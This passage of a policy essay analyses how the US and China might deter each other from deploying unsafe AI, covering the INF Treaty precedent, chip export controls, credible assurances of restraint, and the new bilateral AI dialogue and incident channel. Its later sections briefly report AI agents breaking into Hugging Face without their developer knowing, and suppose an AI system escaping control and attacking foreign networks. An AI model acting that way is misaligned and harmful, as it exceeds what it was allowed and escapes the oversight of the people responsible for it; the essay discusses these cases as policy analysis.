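The end of the INF Treaty is an example of this kind of response. In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia responded with its own accusations, and for more than three years the United States mainly protested. In December 2017 it put two Russian companies linked to the missile on a trade blacklist and began research on a missile of its own. By then, according to American officials, Russia had already started deploying its missile.

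In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August. About two weeks later it tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned.

This was Iklé's third kind of response. The United States gave up its own restraint and returned to roughly where it would have been without a treaty. The threat to withdraw was credible because the United States had something to gain from withdrawing. China had never joined the treaty and had built large numbers of such missiles, and many American officials wanted to be free to match them. That motive also makes it hard to say how much of the withdrawal was a response to Russia.

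But the threat did not bring Russia back into compliance. Russian leaders had complained about the treaty for years, partly because neighbouring countries could build missiles that Russia could not. Losing a treaty is little punishment for a government that no longer wants it. In the game, B's threat to race deters A only if A prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race.

Five years passed between the accusation and the withdrawal. The delay was tolerable because a few dozen more cruise missiles would not have let Russia dominate the United States. If a forbidden AI system might bring dominance within months, a government that took five years to end its own restraint would probably be too late.

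### Chip controls as a penalty

B could instead use economic penalties, but imposing a new sanction means deciding to harm its own economy. Export controls on AI chips have an advantage over most other penalties because controls already in force continue if B does nothing, and B's companies have already adapted to the lost sales.

An existing control can deter A only if A believes that B would lift it in return for compliance. Otherwise A bears the loss whatever it does. In the original example, A gained 100 by deploying and would lose 150 if B retaliated, so B needed to make retaliation look at least 67 per cent likely. Suppose that A already loses 50 from existing controls. If A is certain that B would lift them if A held back, the threshold falls to 33 per cent. If A thinks there is an even chance of relief, the threshold is 50 per cent. If A expects no relief, it stays at 67 per cent.

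American policy in late 2026 gives China little reason to expect relief in return for safer conduct. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which is no longer Nvidia's best. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that few Chinese buyers were ordering it, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said this was because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

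The US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. It took effect on 19 November, the day President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, and that Bessent expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports.

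Trump has suggested that China might get Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. On his return from Asia, he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he pointed out that China would then make its own (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). He would make sales depend on the age of the chips, not on how carefully China tests its AI.

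Beijing has little reason to think that these measures punish recklessness and would end if it behaved well. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures when the November rule came out. Global Times reported in *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* that on 1 December the ministry complained again about the limits on remote computing, and also about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups that Washington accuses of stealing trade secrets. Analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Beijing was prepared to respond to further restrictions with similar ones.

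The controls may still slow China down, which is what their supporters mainly want. But that aim, denial, conflicts with using the controls to bargain, because a government that wants its rival to stay behind will not willingly sell it better chips as a reward. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The reward would have to be substantial, too. Offering more H200s gives China little incentive if it is not buying the ones it can already get, while selling it Blackwells would strengthen the programme that worries Washington.

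A promise of relief would be hard to believe. Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November, and one analyst who spoke to CNA thought this had left him less room to deliver on his promises. Relief will also be worth less to China each year as it makes more of its own chips.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

Every threat depends on an assurance. As Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence*, threatening to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person believes that stopping will keep them safe. A state deciding whether to deploy an unsafe AI compares what happens if it deploys with what happens if it holds back, so the state trying to deter it has to influence both.

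Suppose A is 80 per cent sure that B would retaliate. Deploying then has an expected value of 100 − 120, or −20, so A would normally hold back. But suppose A also fears that B would use its restraint to get far ahead in AI and dominate it, in which case A would lose 200. If A thinks the chance of this is more than 10 per cent, it expects to lose more than 20 by holding back, so it deploys. A promise from B not to exploit A's restraint might then do more to stop A from deploying than a heavier threat.

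American promises not to penalize states that comply are harder to believe because of what happened to the Iran nuclear deal. In 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

### Options for credible American restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), written for GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines how the United States could make such a promise believable. Patell and Guest worry that a foreign government might start a preventive war if it expected the United States to use a decisive advantage to "trample" it, meaning to destroy it as an independent state. They note that fear of being trampled might also lead other governments to develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up. An assurance could therefore reduce unsafe deployment even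 if war was unlikely.

They use "restraint" to mean that the United States would choose not to threaten a rival's survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. It could still develop the AI. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with other ways to avoid war, not that it is the best one. They see it as serving the United States' own interests rather than as a favour to rivals, since the country would gain by avoiding a war with a major power. At some points in the Cold War, the United States shaped its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning.

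Two problems affect every option. First, a cost that would restrain the United States today might mean little to it once AI had made it vastly richer and more powerful. Second, intentions change, because new people take office and because power may change the people who have it, so a rival that believes everything the current American president says could still worry about the next one.

The United States could not reassure China by making a sacrifice up front, although such sacrifices can make threats believable. Suppose a restrained United States would gain 100 by finishing its AI project without being attacked, while an aggressive one would gain 1,000 because it would go on to dominate. The aggressive one would accept any sacrifice that the restrained one would, so the sacrifice would not show China which one it faces. Patell and Guest find the same weakness in sacrifices made in instalments.

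A public promise would restrain the aggressive United States in this example only if the penalty for breaking it exceeded 900. American voters might not punish a president at all for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other states might want to, but they could do little to a country that already dominated them. Patell and Guest think there would still be some penalty, since a country might prefer to prosper with its reputation intact rather than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be large enough.

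They see more promise in costs that the United States could recover by keeping its word, such as assets placed in escrow that it would lose otherwise. This does not depend on voters or on foreign governments keeping their influence. But the assets would still have to be worth more than domination, and the arrangement has no precedent. Like Tan's deposits, it also needs an enforcer.

The strongest assurance would be to make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. American AI systems might lack the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or might refuse to use them even when their operators asked. A rival that was sure of this would have nothing left to fear, but several obstacles stand in the way:

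- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse.
- The rival would have to check every powerful system it knew about and also rule out secret ones.
- A harmless-looking system could still help to invent something that the United States could use against its rivals. Blocking all such research would also block a great deal of useful science.
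- Today's system might help to build a successor without the guarantee. Preventing this would mean fixing some of an AI's goals permanently, which could be dangerous if they turned out to be badly chosen.

A more modest step is for developers to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. This would signal something about American intentions, even if officials could bypass it. Limits built into AI chips could provide stronger assurance, but the technology might take several years to develop.

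Governments can use diplomacy now. Regular meetings give each government some evidence of what the other wants, let them look for shared interests, and show whether their assurances are having any effect. Because the meetings continue, they can also ease the worry that intentions will change. But a government gives up nothing by offering private assurances, so Patell and Guest regard diplomacy as a supplement to measures that require more sacrifice.

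They are pessimistic about persuading a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage. A less certain rival would need much less persuading. In the earlier sabotage example, B expected to lose 160 by attacking A's project and 1,000 if A came to dominate, so an attack that was sure to succeed made sense only if B put the chance of domination above 16 per cent. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 60 per cent chance that A would get it first and a 60 per cent chance that A would then use it against B. Multiplying these gives about a 22 per cent chance of domination, so B attacks. If assurances reduce only the last figure, from 60 to 40 per cent, the chance of domination falls to about 14 per cent and B does not attack.

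This seems to be the best argument in the paper, because it means an assurance can be useful without being fully convincing. The assurance might also have to last only until the rival caught up. However, Patell and Guest discuss only American promises. China would also have to reassure the United States, and most of the same difficulties would apply.

Current American rhetoric gives Chinese officials little evidence of restraint. Trump's announcement of his results in Asia began by claiming "unmatched" economic and diplomatic strength, and his administration presents its lead in AI as something to preserve. Neither statement, however, threatens China's survival.

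### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which differ slightly. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the next exchange would be by November. Beijing called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and said the exchange would be in November.

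It is unclear whether that exchange took place. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the exchange as due that month. At the start of December, neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had happened, though officials could have met without publicity.

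Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Washington the next day, Trump announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails", but he did not say what these would be or when officials would negotiate them.

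Bessent added that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the meeting (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, which operations count as major or how much human involvement would be enough. The agreement would not cover most unsafe deployments, since these happen in companies.

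The incident channel is more relevant, but both governments have left most of it undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the outset that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Bessent said either side should be able to warn the other promptly. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

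Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A cross-border break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's.

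Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because otherwise officials would have nothing to pass on. Even an excellent hotline would have gone unused during the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

A working channel could still prevent some dangerous mistakes. If an American system escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, Washington could say that it was an accident and that officials were trying to shut the system down. Beijing would have less reason to treat the attack as deliberate or to read a legal delay as a refusal. But Washington would also be admitting fault. If it expected Beijing to use the admission to justify sanctions, it might say nothing. Beijing might do the same if a Chinese system escaped. An incident channel therefore needs an assurance, perhaps a promise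 that a state which gives prompt warning will face lighter penalties or none. The two governments have announced no such assurance.

The dialogue also grew out of the trade talks and has the same leaders, so it has senior attention and officials who already meet regularly. But it could suffer if the trade truce collapsed in January or if Beijing retaliated against the November chip rule. Trump and Xi may be able to settle some of the details soon. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

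In a Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That would bring the dialogue closer to preventing unsafe deployment, though it would not cover systems that developers use internally.

### Whether a treaty is feasible

In 2026, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the AI security company Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators for *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. He also said that nobody yet has the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped.

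The Harris brothers expect a different route to an agreement. In their scenario, an AI system causes a disaster, such as a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million, and Trump and Xi then negotiate a slowdown directly. The brothers want the United States to prepare ways to enforce such a deal in advance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, is also doubtful about ambitious agreements. He told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could bear, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

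Others are more hopeful. Martin and Kelly think restraint would serve both countries, and Harack and colleagues think a few years of work could make rules for data centres verifiable. These are mostly claims about what is possible, so they could all be true even if the negotiators are right about what governments will sign.

Jeremie Harris's objection to verification concerns today's technology, which Harack and colleagues agree is not ready. They disagree more about whether governments will get it ready in time. A disaster might make leaders willing to agree, but it would not quickly produce tested equipment.

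The Senate is an obstacle to a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, but governments can make agreements in other ways. In 1972 the United States accepted limits on its long-range nuclear missiles through an interim agreement that needed only a majority in each chamber of Congress. The Iran deal was a political commitment that the Senate never ratified, and neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel needed a vote.

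If a president makes an agreement alone, the next president can end it alone, as Trump did with the Iran deal. China would have to consider this before giving up anything it could not quickly rebuild. It would risk less with an agreement made of small, reversible steps, in which each side could resume what it had stopped as soon as the other did. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that she expected no breakthrough in November, but that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.
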